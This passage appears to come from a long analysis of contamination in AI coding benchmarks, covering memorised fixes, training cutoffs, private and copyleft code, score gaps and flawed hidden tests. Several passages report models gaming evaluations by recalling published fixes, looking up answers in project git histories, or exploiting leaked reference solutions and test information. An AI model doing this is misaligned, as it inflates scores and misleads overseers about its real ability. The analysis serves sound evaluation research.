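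If Mythos Preview resolved the flagged tasks at its usual rate and would have failed all of them without memory, recall would account for between 7.5 and 14 points of its 93.9% on Verified. That is a rough upper limit, and the real figure is probably much lower, because a model may have memorized the solution to a task it could solve anyway. In one case, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the official patch, down to the same helper functions. However, the limit covers only recall that the screen can detect, and partial recall may leave no trace in the patch.

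Anthropic also screened Claude Opus 4.7 and reported that its lead over Opus 4.6 held without the flagged tasks. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* complains that Anthropic still published a score of 64.3% on the full benchmark and did not say which tasks it had flagged. Readers who wanted to compare that score with GPT-5.5's 58.6% therefore could not remove the suspect tasks themselves. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish a second score for the cleaner subset, which would solve this problem.

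Outside testers can also screen for recall. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on its own secure coding benchmark and counted recall as cheating. It confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks (19%), almost always because the model had memorised the project's published fix. That is a larger share than Anthropic's screen removed, but the models, tasks and criteria all differed. Endor Labs also points out that no prompt instruction can prevent this kind of cheating.

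### Training the same model with and without the tasks

A more direct measurement would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included the test material. Both would attempt the same tasks, so researchers wouldn't need a second set of equal difficulty. The difference between their scores would be the effect of exposure to the test material.

Researchers have trained models on test material in small-scale experiments. In the most striking case, training on reworded HumanEval problems more than doubled a CodeLlama model's score. But test material is highly concentrated in the training data for such experiments, so they probably overstate the effect of a few hundred fixes among the 7.5 million Python repositories of a collection like The Stack v2.

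For SWE-bench, it would be difficult to decide what to leave out of the training data. Every recent copy of Django contains the old fixes, so the developer would have to train on copies from before each fix and also delete the pull requests and discussions. Leaving Django out entirely would be easier, but the model would then also lose its general knowledge of the project, and the experiment would measure the combined effect of both losses.

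The developer could divide the 500 tasks at random and train two models, each with the fixes for a different half. Each task would then be familiar to one model and new to the other, so the developer would not need a model that had seen none of them. Any general difference in skill between the models would cancel out. If their results differed on 12% of the tasks, the margin of error would be about three points (1.96 × √(0.12/500) ≈ 0.03). With a single model trained on one random half, the margin would be about seven points at a resolve rate of 80%, hardly better than in BenchChecker's comparison. But training a leading model twice would be very expensive, and a cheaper experiment with small models could underestimate the effect, because small models memorise less.

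## Is code dated after the cutoff really unseen?

Because training a leading model twice is so expensive, testers usually try to avoid exposure by using post-cutoff or private tasks. Their results then depend on the model not having seen those tasks, which is harder to establish than it seems.

### When did the training data end?

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on code quality, lists the cutoffs that developers give for their recent models. They range from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for the Anthropic models current in October 2026. Four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Z.ai and Moonshot) gave no cutoff in the sources that Kadam examined. However, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) lists documented cutoffs of July 2024 for a version of DeepSeek-V3 and December 2024 for a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Apparently it can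 be hard to find out whether a developer has stated a cutoff.

Testers who can't find a model's training cutoff have to estimate it. Wu and colleagues, who built BenchChecker, assumed that the training data ended three months before the model's release. That is accurate enough for their purpose, because most of the fixes they looked for were much older than the models. In a post-cutoff test, however, an estimate that is too early lets in tasks that the model may have trained on. SWE-rebench counts from the release date, which is safer as long as the developer does not later update the model under the same name, but this rule excludes a few months of usable tasks.

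A single cutoff date can also mislead, because developers may collect data for pre-training and post-training at different times. Kadam gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training data ends in September 2025 but whose post-training data includes material from as late as May 2026. A tester who knew only the first date would wrongly assume that the model could not have seen a bug fix from January 2026. Similarly, xAI used data from as late as June 2026 in what it calls supplemental training for Grok 4.6. Post-training collections are much smaller than pre-training ones, so they are less likely to include any particular fix, but they may contain many tasks of the kind that coding tests use.

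Testers can check a stated cutoff by looking for a drop in the model's pass rate at that date. To allow for newer problems being harder, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* adds control models whose training data extends past the last problem. The controls could have seen every problem, so any drop in their scores should come from difficulty alone:

J = gap(M) − gap(M₀)

Here gap(M) is the tested model's pass rate before its cutoff minus its pass rate after it, and gap(M₀) is the same difference for the controls. If the model falls from 70% to 55% and the controls fall from 72% to 62%, J is 15 − 10 = 5 points. A clear jump at the stated cutoff is evidence that the date is correct. The absence of a jump means little, because a model can train on problems without doing better on them, as Claude 3 seems to have done with LiveCodeBench.

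Even with an exact cutoff, few tasks may be dated after it. By early December 2026, a model with a June 2026 cutoff had about five months of new tasks. At 57 tasks a month, the size of SWE-rebench's February set, that would be 285 tasks, and a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

Dated benchmarks also expire when their builders stop adding problems. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, but Kadam notes that the newest are from April 2025, so none are new to a model trained on later data. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro covers July to September 2025. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live were still adding tasks in October 2026.

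### New repositories can contain old code

Whether a model could have seen a piece of code depends on when the code first became public. A repository's creation date records when somebody set it up on GitHub, which may be years later. A fork starts as a complete copy of another project, templates give many new projects the same starting files, programmers copy modules they need, and students upload their own versions of the same course project. Conversely, a company may publish a program that it wrote ten years ago and kept private, which no model would have seen before.

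Wu and colleagues measured how often models show signs of having memorised apparently new repositories. They took 580 repositories, all dated between October 6 and December 31, 2023, from the code-completion benchmark RepoBench. They then applied the first stage of BenchChecker, which tests whether a model can complete rare words in a project's recurring code. They found strong signs of memorisation in 78 repositories (13%) for CodeLlama-34B, 82 (14%) for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 (12%) for GPT-4o, which they round to about 15%.

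These models are old, but CodeLlama is still the most informative case. Meta released it in August 2023, before any of the repositories existed, so it can only have recognised code that was already available elsewhere, or guessed well. GPT-4o, however, may have trained on some of the repositories themselves. LiveCodeBench dates its official cutoff to November 2023, although Wu and colleagues say the repositories hardly overlap with the models' reported cutoffs.

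The test flagged one repository, xuechengzaixian, for all three models. It combines several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

Some of the other flags could be due to chance. The test uses a 5% threshold, so it may wrongly flag up to 29 of 580 unfamiliar repositories. Subtracting those would leave 39 to 53 repositories, or 7–9%. In a separate trial, the team tested models trained on The Stack v2, which ends in September 2023, on popular repositories created after that month. Reused code, rather than chance, explained 90.3% of the cases in which BenchChecker wrongly reported that a model had trained on one of these repositories. For example, one business application included standard starting code for the Java framework Spring, and the models could complete rare names from it such as `AuthorizationScope`.

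Models also scored better on the repositories flagged as familiar. On RepoBench, which asks a model to predict a line that uses code from another file, their rate of exact matches was up to 60% higher in those repositories. Memory may not explain all of that difference, because projects built from templates contain many standard lines that a model could predict without having memorized them.

RealClassEval found no clear gap between models' scores on seen and unseen classes. It chose the unseen classes by repository creation date, so some may contain older code, which would raise scores on the unseen group and narrow the gap. If only about one class in eight were affected, as in RepoBench, the effect on the average would probably be small.

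Tests built from bug fixes depend less on the age of the repository. Most SWE-rebench tasks could come from projects that a model knows well and still be valid tests, provided the fix is new. Even then, someone may have made the same fix earlier in a fork.

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) describes a way to find a file's first public appearance. The method uses World of Code, an archive of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public projects. Git, the program that records a project's history, gives each version of a file an identifier calculated from its contents, so identical files have the same identifier in every project. Looking up the identifier shows which projects contain the file and which had it first. A tester could look up every file that a gold patch produces, but would miss edited copies, since changing a single character changes the identifier.

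Code written by AI is even harder to trace. Jahanshahi and Mockus regard it as a kind of copy that hides its source. A project written last month with an AI tool may therefore contain patterns from much older code, and nothing in its history would show this.

### Finding the answer during the test

When testers build a task from a recent bug fix, the fix is usually public before the test begins, so an agent that never trained on it may still be able to look it up. Testers can prevent such lookups, which are not contamination.

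A model may be able to find the solution in the project's own history. A copy of the repository made after the fix still contains that fix in its history, even if the tester has restored the files to their earlier state. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories. An agent with internet access might also find the pull request, a discussion of the bug or a newer release of the software.

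The standard defences are to delete later history and block network access, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified. Testers then have to install the project's dependencies in advance, in versions from before the fix. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the scaffold must still be able to contact them. Testers therefore have to switch off any web search the provider offers, as SWE-rebench does for Claude Code and Codex.

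Models can score much higher when they have access to answers. Kadam cites a study in which models exploited leaked reference solutions and hidden information about the tests, and did "substantially worse" once the researchers removed them. A private project's fixes are not on the web, but its version history may contain them, so private projects need the same precautions.

### What keeps private code out of training?

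Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, combine several kinds of protection. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Is the code public? | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | No | No |

The held-out set is meant to show whether developers have tuned their models to the published tasks. The two sets come from similar projects, so if a model did much better on the public set, a likely reason would be that the tasks in that set were published. The comparison would not show how much the model gains from knowing the projects, because their code is public in both sets.

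For the commercial set, the team bought code from startups. Web crawlers cannot collect this code, but a model developer could still get it. The startups' programmers may have used AI coding tools on it, and a startup that sells its code to a benchmark builder could also sell it to an AI company. Private projects also contain public libraries and templates, so any model will have been trained on parts of them.

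Testing a commercial model creates a further risk, because testers usually have to send the code to the model's provider. Deng and colleagues published commercial-set scores for five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran open models on their own hardware, which avoids that risk. To avoid leaking the commercial tasks, they also used only the public set for their detailed analyses, one of which used GPT-5 to read other models' failed attempts.

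A provider sees the task description, the files the model reads and the model's attempted solution. The tester can withhold the gold patch and the hidden tests. The first test is still fair, because the model finished training before it received the task. But if the provider keeps the material, it could train the next model on the tasks and on earlier attempts, some of them correct. A contract can forbid this, but testers usually have no way to check that the provider complies.

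This weakens the main argument for private tests, that testers can reuse them for each new generation of models. A private test is most trustworthy the first time a provider receives it. Testers can keep it useful for longer by holding back some tasks from everyone, then using them later to check whether scores on the others have become inflated.

### Do copyleft licences deter training?

For the other two sets in SWE-bench Pro, which total 1,589 tasks, Deng and colleagues chose projects with the GPL or similar copyleft licences. They argue that these licences create legal barriers to using the code in commercial training data.

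*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) explains why a model developer might worry about training on copyleft code. Weak copyleft licences require people to share only the parts they modified, while strong ones, such as the GPL, typically cover any entire work derived from the code. If a language model counts as a work derived from its training data, its developer might have to release the model under the same licence. A company that sells access to its models would have good reason to avoid that risk.

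Some developers avoid copyleft material. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a "Dutch-first" training collection, leaves out text whose licence requires derived works to carry the same terms. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) reports that Meta kept only permissively licensed code from a public GitHub collection when it trained LLaMA, and that StarCoder 2's training data excludes copyleft files.

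But the deterrent depends on an unsettled legal question, as GPT-NL's builders acknowledge, and a developer who expects courts to reject the argument may train on the code anyway. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that popular early code models such as CodeBERT and CodeGen had been trained on collections containing copyleft code, and that only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid it. Most developers also do not say what they exclude. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* uses copyleft projects as unfamiliar code for 18 models, but found documented licence filters for only two.

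Licence filters also miss copies. The Stack v2 records the licence of the repository where its builders found a file, which may not be the file's original source. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that code with restrictive licences gets into the collection this way. If someone copies a GPL file into a permissively licensed project, the filter accepts it, and a developer who tries to respect the original licence will still train on it.

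In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, so the licences had not kept everything out of training data. The signs of recall were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. The licences may have helped, but Pro's gold patches are also much harder to reproduce from memory. They average 107 lines across four files, whereas none of the gold patches in OpenAI's published examples from SWE-bench Verified changed more than seven lines.

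The public tasks have also been on the web since 2025, so models with 2026 cutoffs may have trained on the benchmark itself. OpenAI advises benchmark builders to password-protect their test files, and model developers to filter out any document with a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after the audit, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

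Copyleft seems more useful as one precaution among several. For *SWE-PRBench*, a test of code review, Kumar (2026) favours GPL-licensed and less popular projects, and uses only pull requests from the six months before the collection closed. Kumar does not claim that these precautions eliminate contamination, and recommends that future tests use only changes merged after each model's cutoff.

### Checks on an "unseen" test

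The models' answers can reveal exposure that the tester did not expect. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks models to build complete programs from a specification, is based on public projects and so needs such a check. It takes every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens in the model's code (G₁₂) and in the original (R₁₂), and calculates the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the original:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

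Claude Fable 5's overlap with the original code exceeded 50% in 30 cases and reached 98%. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 15%. The low overlap of these two models suggests that the tasks do not require nearly identical code, so Fable 5 had probably memorised some of the originals. Similar copying on a supposedly unseen test would show that the answers had leaked, but low overlap would not rule out a leak.

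Testers would have good grounds for calling a test unseen if they could show that:

- each fix first became public after the model's release, or after a stated cutoff that covers post-training too;
- a search of public code finds no earlier copy of the fix, including in forks;
- the agent had no access to later project history or the internet, and the logs of its successful runs show no sign that it found the answer;
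- for private tasks, no provider had received them before the model finished training, or any that had was under contract not to train on them;
- for copyleft projects older than the cutoff, the developer has documented a licence filter that also catches copies;
- the model's solutions are no closer to the originals than those of a model that cannot have seen them.

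## Why do models score lower on fresh and private projects?

If a model scores 20 points lower on a test that meets all these conditions than on SWE-bench Verified, the reason may be that it can no longer recall answers. But testers who switch to new code usually change other things too, and any of those changes can lower a score.

The new tasks may be harder. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, whereas Deng and colleagues kept only tasks with at least ten changed lines for SWE-bench Pro. The programming languages may also differ. SWE-bench Verified is all Python, while Pro's public set also includes Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In Deng and colleagues' runs, some models resolved over 30% of the Go and Python tasks, while rates for JavaScript and TypeScript ranged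 from almost zero to more than 30%, depending on the model.

The scaffold also affects a model's score. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's own scaffold and 41.0% in the one Scale AI uses for its leaderboard, according to Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents. To avoid such differences, the Center for AI Safety reran the public set with every model in the same scaffold, which offers only a command line. A model may also score lower because it gets fewer turns or a smaller budget on the new test, or because the new tasks happen to be ones it is bad at.

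RealClassEval, which kept the language and type of task the same, found no clear gap between seen and unseen classes. The larger gaps come from tests that changed several things at once.

### Tighter limits on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro seems well suited to measuring the effect of private code, since one team built all three of its sets by the same method. Engineers took pairs of consecutive commits that fix a bug or add a feature, and people then wrote up each task in detail. One public task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The model must make the site look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no record of it. A list of requirements gives details that the tests depend on but the model couldn't guess, such as the exact form of a web address.

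Without the added requirements and the names that the tests expect, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. If the write-ups for one set were slightly less complete than those for the other, that alone could produce a gap in scores.

Researchers can compare the 731 public tasks with the 276 tasks from 18 startups' private code. Deng and colleagues do not plan to show results for the held-out set on the public leaderboards.

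In the paper's two main results tables, GPT-5, at high effort, scores 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the startups' code, but the limits set on the runs may explain part of this gap. Deng and colleagues state on the benchmark's project page that most of the scores in the public table come from runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. In another of the paper's tables, which covers the same public tasks with limits of 50 turns and $2, GPT-5 scored 25.9%. This is about 16 points below its score in the main public table, while the full gap between the public and private scores is about 26 points.

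Deng and colleagues don't give separate limits for the startups' tasks. Their general settings allow 50 turns, and Scale AI describes the 250-turn runs as an addition to earlier, more limited ones. The capped public runs are therefore the best match, although the $2 limit on the startups' tasks is an inference.

The launch figures from September 2025 fit this explanation. Deng and colleagues report in the launch post that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8% and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. The post also gives GPT-5's public score as 23.3%, which matches the paper's capped run at medium effort, so 23.1% may be a slip, though the difference hardly matters here.

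The 50-turn limit hurt some models more than others. Of GPT-5's failed attempts under the limit, 73% ended without a submitted patch, compared with 26% for Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 often filled its context window or got stuck in a loop, and its score on the public set rose from 17.6% to 42.7% with the looser limits. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting figure matches the score from a run with the turn limit, so part of the increase may come from looser limits.

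The same turn limit can lower scores more on unfamiliar projects than on familiar ones. When Chen and colleagues disguised familiar projects with SchrodingerRepo, GPT-5.1's average rose from 20 actions per task to 33. If a model needs 40 turns to fix a bug in a project it knows and 60 to fix a similar bug in a startup's code, a limit of 50 turns makes it fail only the second task. That failure would reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the startup's code, even if the model had never memorised any fixes.

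### How much of the gap could be chance?

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ different tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For Opus 4.1, this gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.227 × 0.773/731 + 0.178 × 0.822/276) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points. Its gap is 4.9 points, so chance could account for all of it. With the launch figures for GPT-5, the gap is 8.2 points and the margin is 5.2, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. The table applies the same formula to all the models that Deng and colleagues ran on both sets, using the capped public scores.

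| Model | Public, 50 turns and $2 | Startups' code | Gap in points, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

Every row shows a lower score, but the rows are not independent evidence, because all the models will do worse on the startups' tasks if those tasks are harder for reasons other than being private.

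The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project have a lot in common. On some public projects every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, and on others some models resolved more than half. For conclusions about private code in general, the sample is therefore better treated as 18 startups compared with 11 public projects. If a model's success rate has a standard deviation of 12 points between projects, which is plausible given the range above, the margin is 1.96 × √(12²/11 + 12²/18), or about nine points. The gap for GPT-5 at high effort slightly exceeds that margin, and the other gaps fall within it.

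In the launch post, Deng and colleagues conclude from the drop in scores that current models are less capable of solving novel problems in commercial codebases. That may be true, but the scores don't establish it, because the startups' tasks could also be larger or use more JavaScript. Outsiders cannot check this, since the paper breaks down its results by language, project and patch size only for the public set.

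### The private leaderboard in September 2026

Newer models do much better on the startups' code. Morph copied Scale's private leaderboard on September 14, 2026, when Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 51.5%. Four models ran in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both leaderboards, so their scores are the easiest to compare. The margins in the last column combine Scale's margins for each score.

| Model | Public | Startups' code | Gap in points, with margin |
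|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Other gaps are harder to interpret. In Morph's copy, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 45.9% to 23.4%, which Morph calls the sharpest fall in its table. But the copy doesn't give the turn limits for the private runs, and GPT-5's scores show how much those limits can matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 46.1% to 32.2%, but it ran in mini-swe-agent on the public set and, according to Morph, in an older scaffold on the private one.

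Opus 4.6's small gap could mean that it depends little on familiar code, or that it looked up fixes in the projects' histories. Morph relays a user's report that SWE-bench Pro's public tasks came with the project's full history, and that Opus 4.6 in mini-swe-agent used it to look up fixes in 21 of 100 tasks. Scale has not said whether its own runs used a corrected version. If the startups' tasks also came with their full history, a model could have looked up fixes there too, which would have kept its score up on code it had never seen.

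On September 22, 2026, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Morph describes as a validated public set of 642 tasks. OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. If Scale removed tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, scores on the public set should rise. The gap between public and private scores would then widen without any change in the models, unless Scale had cleaned the private set in the same way.

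### SWE-bench-Live: a large fall within familiar projects

Fresh public issues allow a closer comparison because some come from the same projects as the old ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which started with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects. All the issues are dated between January 2024 and April 2025.

A language model sets up each project, as in SWE-rebench. Old projects often fail to install because the installer downloads the newest versions of other packages. Zhang and colleagues solved this by restricting the installer to versions that existed at the time of the bug.

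Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the OpenHands scaffold, resolved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The margin of error is about five points, so chance cannot explain the 24-point drop. The language and scaffold cannot explain it either, because they were the same for both benchmarks. Project size apparently does not explain it, since SWE-bench-Live's projects are smaller, averaging 85,000 lines of Python compared with 438,000 for SWE-bench's.

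Zhang and colleagues also found that the model resolved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects are simpler. This would be expected if familiarity with a project helps, but the difference could be due to chance. The overall rate of 19.25% implies that roughly 120 of the 1,319 tasks came from SWE-bench projects, so the four-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. Even with twice as many tasks from those projects, the margin would be about six points.

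Between Verified and new SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, the score drops by 20 points, which is most of the total drop. Unfamiliar projects therefore cannot be the main reason for the lower score. The main reason could be that models recall Verified's fixes, which had been public for years. The other obvious candidate, as with SWE-rebench, is that people screened Verified's tasks. SWE-bench-Live only checks automatically that the human fix works and that the test results are stable, which would not catch a vague issue.

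Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitting to old benchmarks. But their comparison is not a strict post-cutoff test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, after most of the issues in SWE-bench-Live were posted, so the SWE-rebench team would have marked its result as possibly contaminated. The model may have trained on some of the new fixes too. If so, the drop in its score understates how much it gained from training on the old fixes, unless screening accounts for the rest of the drop.

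### The K Prize and its 7.5%

The K Prize tasks were certainly new, because the organisers collected them only after entrants had submitted their systems. The first winner, announced in July 2025, scored 7.5%. By then, the best entries on SWE-bench Verified had passed 75%.

The K Prize limited computing power, and entrants mainly used small open models, which have also done badly on public tasks. In SWE-rebench's comparison, one such model resolved less than 5% of SWE-bench Verified. The winning system might therefore have scored no higher on the old tasks, so the difference between its score and public scores may not show how much scores fall on unseen issues. The organisers could test this by running the system on SWE-bench Verified with the same computing power.

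### Comparing two gaps instead of one

A control can separate recall from difficulty. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* takes the gap between a tested model's scores on old and new problems, and subtracts the same gap for models that could have trained on both. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of harder tasks, worse write-ups and anything else that affects the tested and control models equally.

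The control can also be a solver that has seen neither the old tasks nor the new ones, such as a model whose training ended before either set appeared, or a group of programmers who don't know the projects. It only needs equal exposure to both sets. LiveCodeBench made an informal comparison of this kind, using GPT-4-Turbo as the control for DeepSeek's drop in performance on newer LeetCode problems.

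A good control for bug fixes is hard to find. SWE-bench's tasks are so old that a model trained before any of them became public would solve almost none, and a control with very low scores is misleading. Suppose the new tasks are harder by an amount that halves a model's odds of success. A model that scores 50% on the old tasks would then score 33% on the new ones, a loss of 17 points, while a control at 10% would fall to about 5%, a loss of 5 points. The 12-point difference would look like recall, even though recall played no part. Comparing changes in the odds would avoid this error, but a weak model's odds are uncertain because they depend on a handful of solved tasks.

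The same calculation can be done with recent SWE-bench Pro scores. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the startups' code than on the public projects, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower, a difference of 10.9. The greater difficulty of the private tasks should largely cancel out, because both models attempted the same tasks and their public scores are fairly close. But neither model is a control that had not seen the public projects. The difference might mean that GPT-5.4 gained more from exposure to those projects, or that it is worse at the kind of software these startups write.

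### One model in four languages

*Perish or Flourish* (Lang, Lang et al., 2026) provides an unusual control because the model and the tasks stay the same and only the programming language changes. The researchers asked OpenAI models to solve 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025 in each of Java, Scala, OCaml and Haskell. LeetCode has no starting code for OCaml or Haskell, so the team wrote a program that generates it from the site's Python version. LeetCode solutions in these two languages are probably rare on the web.

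On problems newer than its training cutoff, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a lower pass rate in Java and Scala but not in OCaml or Haskell. If the newer problems were simply harder, its pass rate should have fallen in all four languages. The pattern instead fits the idea that GPT-4o had learned from posted solutions to the older problems.

Its overall results make the control less convincing:

| Language | Passed all tests | Did not compile |
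|---|---|---|
| Java | 43.7% | 6.2% |
| Scala | 38.8% | 9.6% |
| OCaml | 36.2% | 21.1% |
| Haskell | 27.2% | 21.4% |

A low score has less room to fall. If newer problems were hard enough to lower GPT-4o's score by five points in Java, the same change in the odds of success would lower its Haskell score by about four. If, say, 300 of the 721 problems were dated after the cutoff, the margin of error for a change in the Haskell score would be nearly seven points, so a real increase in difficulty could go unnoticed.

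About a fifth of the OCaml and Haskell programs didn't compile, usually because of a syntax or type error. These errors have little to do with how hard the problem is or whether the model remembers the solution, so they also make the score less sensitive to both.

The objection that low scores have little room to fall is weaker for OCaml than for Haskell. GPT-4o's overall score in OCaml was less than three points below its score in Scala, so a lack of room can hardly explain why only the Scala score declined. The result is still only suggestive, because GPT-4o might have remembered a method from a Java solution and rewritten it in OCaml. Exposure would then have raised the score in the control language too, and the comparison would understate its effect.

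### Opposite results on old and new problems

The review by Kadam from October 2026 includes new experiments with current models, on both old and post-cutoff tests. The old test is HumanEval+, which the models have probably trained on. The new ones are Codeforces contests held after July 1, 2026, and DeepSWE's commissioned tasks. These are the results when each model simply gets the task and answers once:

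| Model | HumanEval+ | New contests | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 23.0% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |

Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B have nearly the same score on HumanEval+ but are 42 points apart on the new contests. A difference-in-differences comparison of these scores does not show that Gemma gained 42 points from recall, because both models were trained long after HumanEval was published and neither is an unexposed control. HumanEval+ is also so easy that a model much better at programming than Gemma cannot score much higher on it.

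Kadam mainly studied techniques for improving generated code, such as having a model write a plan first, criticise and revise its own program, or correct problems that an automatic code checker finds. Comparing each technique with a plain request to the same model keeps exposure constant. Seven techniques lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ by 7.7 to 11.1 points. On the new contests, they changed its score by between −1.5 and +2.9 points, within a margin of about six points.

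A wider comparison of 66 techniques on the same model also gave opposite results on old and new tests. On the old tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, 58 techniques scored below the plain request. On the new contests, 57 scored above it, although all the differences there were small. Researchers who used only the old tests would conclude that most of these techniques make code less correct.

One explanation is that a model may have memorized a HumanEval solution and reproduce it when given a plain prompt, while instructions to plan or revise may lead it away from that solution. It has no memorized solutions to new contest problems, so the instructions can't have this effect there. The other explanation is that a model scoring 96% on 164 problems can gain only about six more but can lose nearly 158, so almost any change in method will lower its score. Kadam concludes that results on the new contests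 can't show which explanation is right, because no model scores close to the maximum on them.

Some of the results favour the second explanation. gpt-oss-120b could also have trained on HumanEval, but it started at 81%, and every technique that Kadam tried on it raised its score. On DeepSWE, whose tasks came out about a month after Opus 5.5's training cutoff, four techniques lowered the model's score by 6.7 to 8.9 points, just beyond the margin. Techniques can evidently lower a model's score even when it has no remembered answer.

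Newly written problems as easy as HumanEval's would be a better test. If Gemma again scored about 96% with a plain request and ten points lower when told to plan first, recall could not explain those scores.

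## Do the hidden tests grade correctly, and who can check them?

Newly written problems still need tests, and if those tests are wrong, it doesn't help that no model has seen the problems. Suppose a model really solves a share s of the tasks, and the tests reject a share b of its correct solutions and accept a share a of its wrong ones. Then

score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

This formula does not depend on how new or secret the code is. With b = 24% and a = 8.5%, figures from an audit of SWE-bench Pro discussed below, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 62.5%, and one that solves 40% scores 35.5%. A 40-point difference in ability becomes a 27-point difference in scores.

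Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives the rule that testers may hide the test cases but not the requirements. If the instructions ask for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the tester can keep the particular files secret but shouldn't also test whether the program reads YAML.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from pull requests, where developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI examined these tests in the same February 2026 audit that showed models reproducing gold patches from memory. It selected the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

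In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to pyreverse, a tool in the code checker Pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The gold patch does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, and the test file imports that function by name. If a model puts the same logic elsewhere, the import fails and the tests cannot run. SWE-bench's builders had tried to remove tasks that depend on such names, but their filter and the reviewers of the Verified subset both missed this one.

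In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One example involves SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder. The issue described a bug where the function misses the root zero in certain cases. The original pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

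The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be common, and did not review the other 362. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500.

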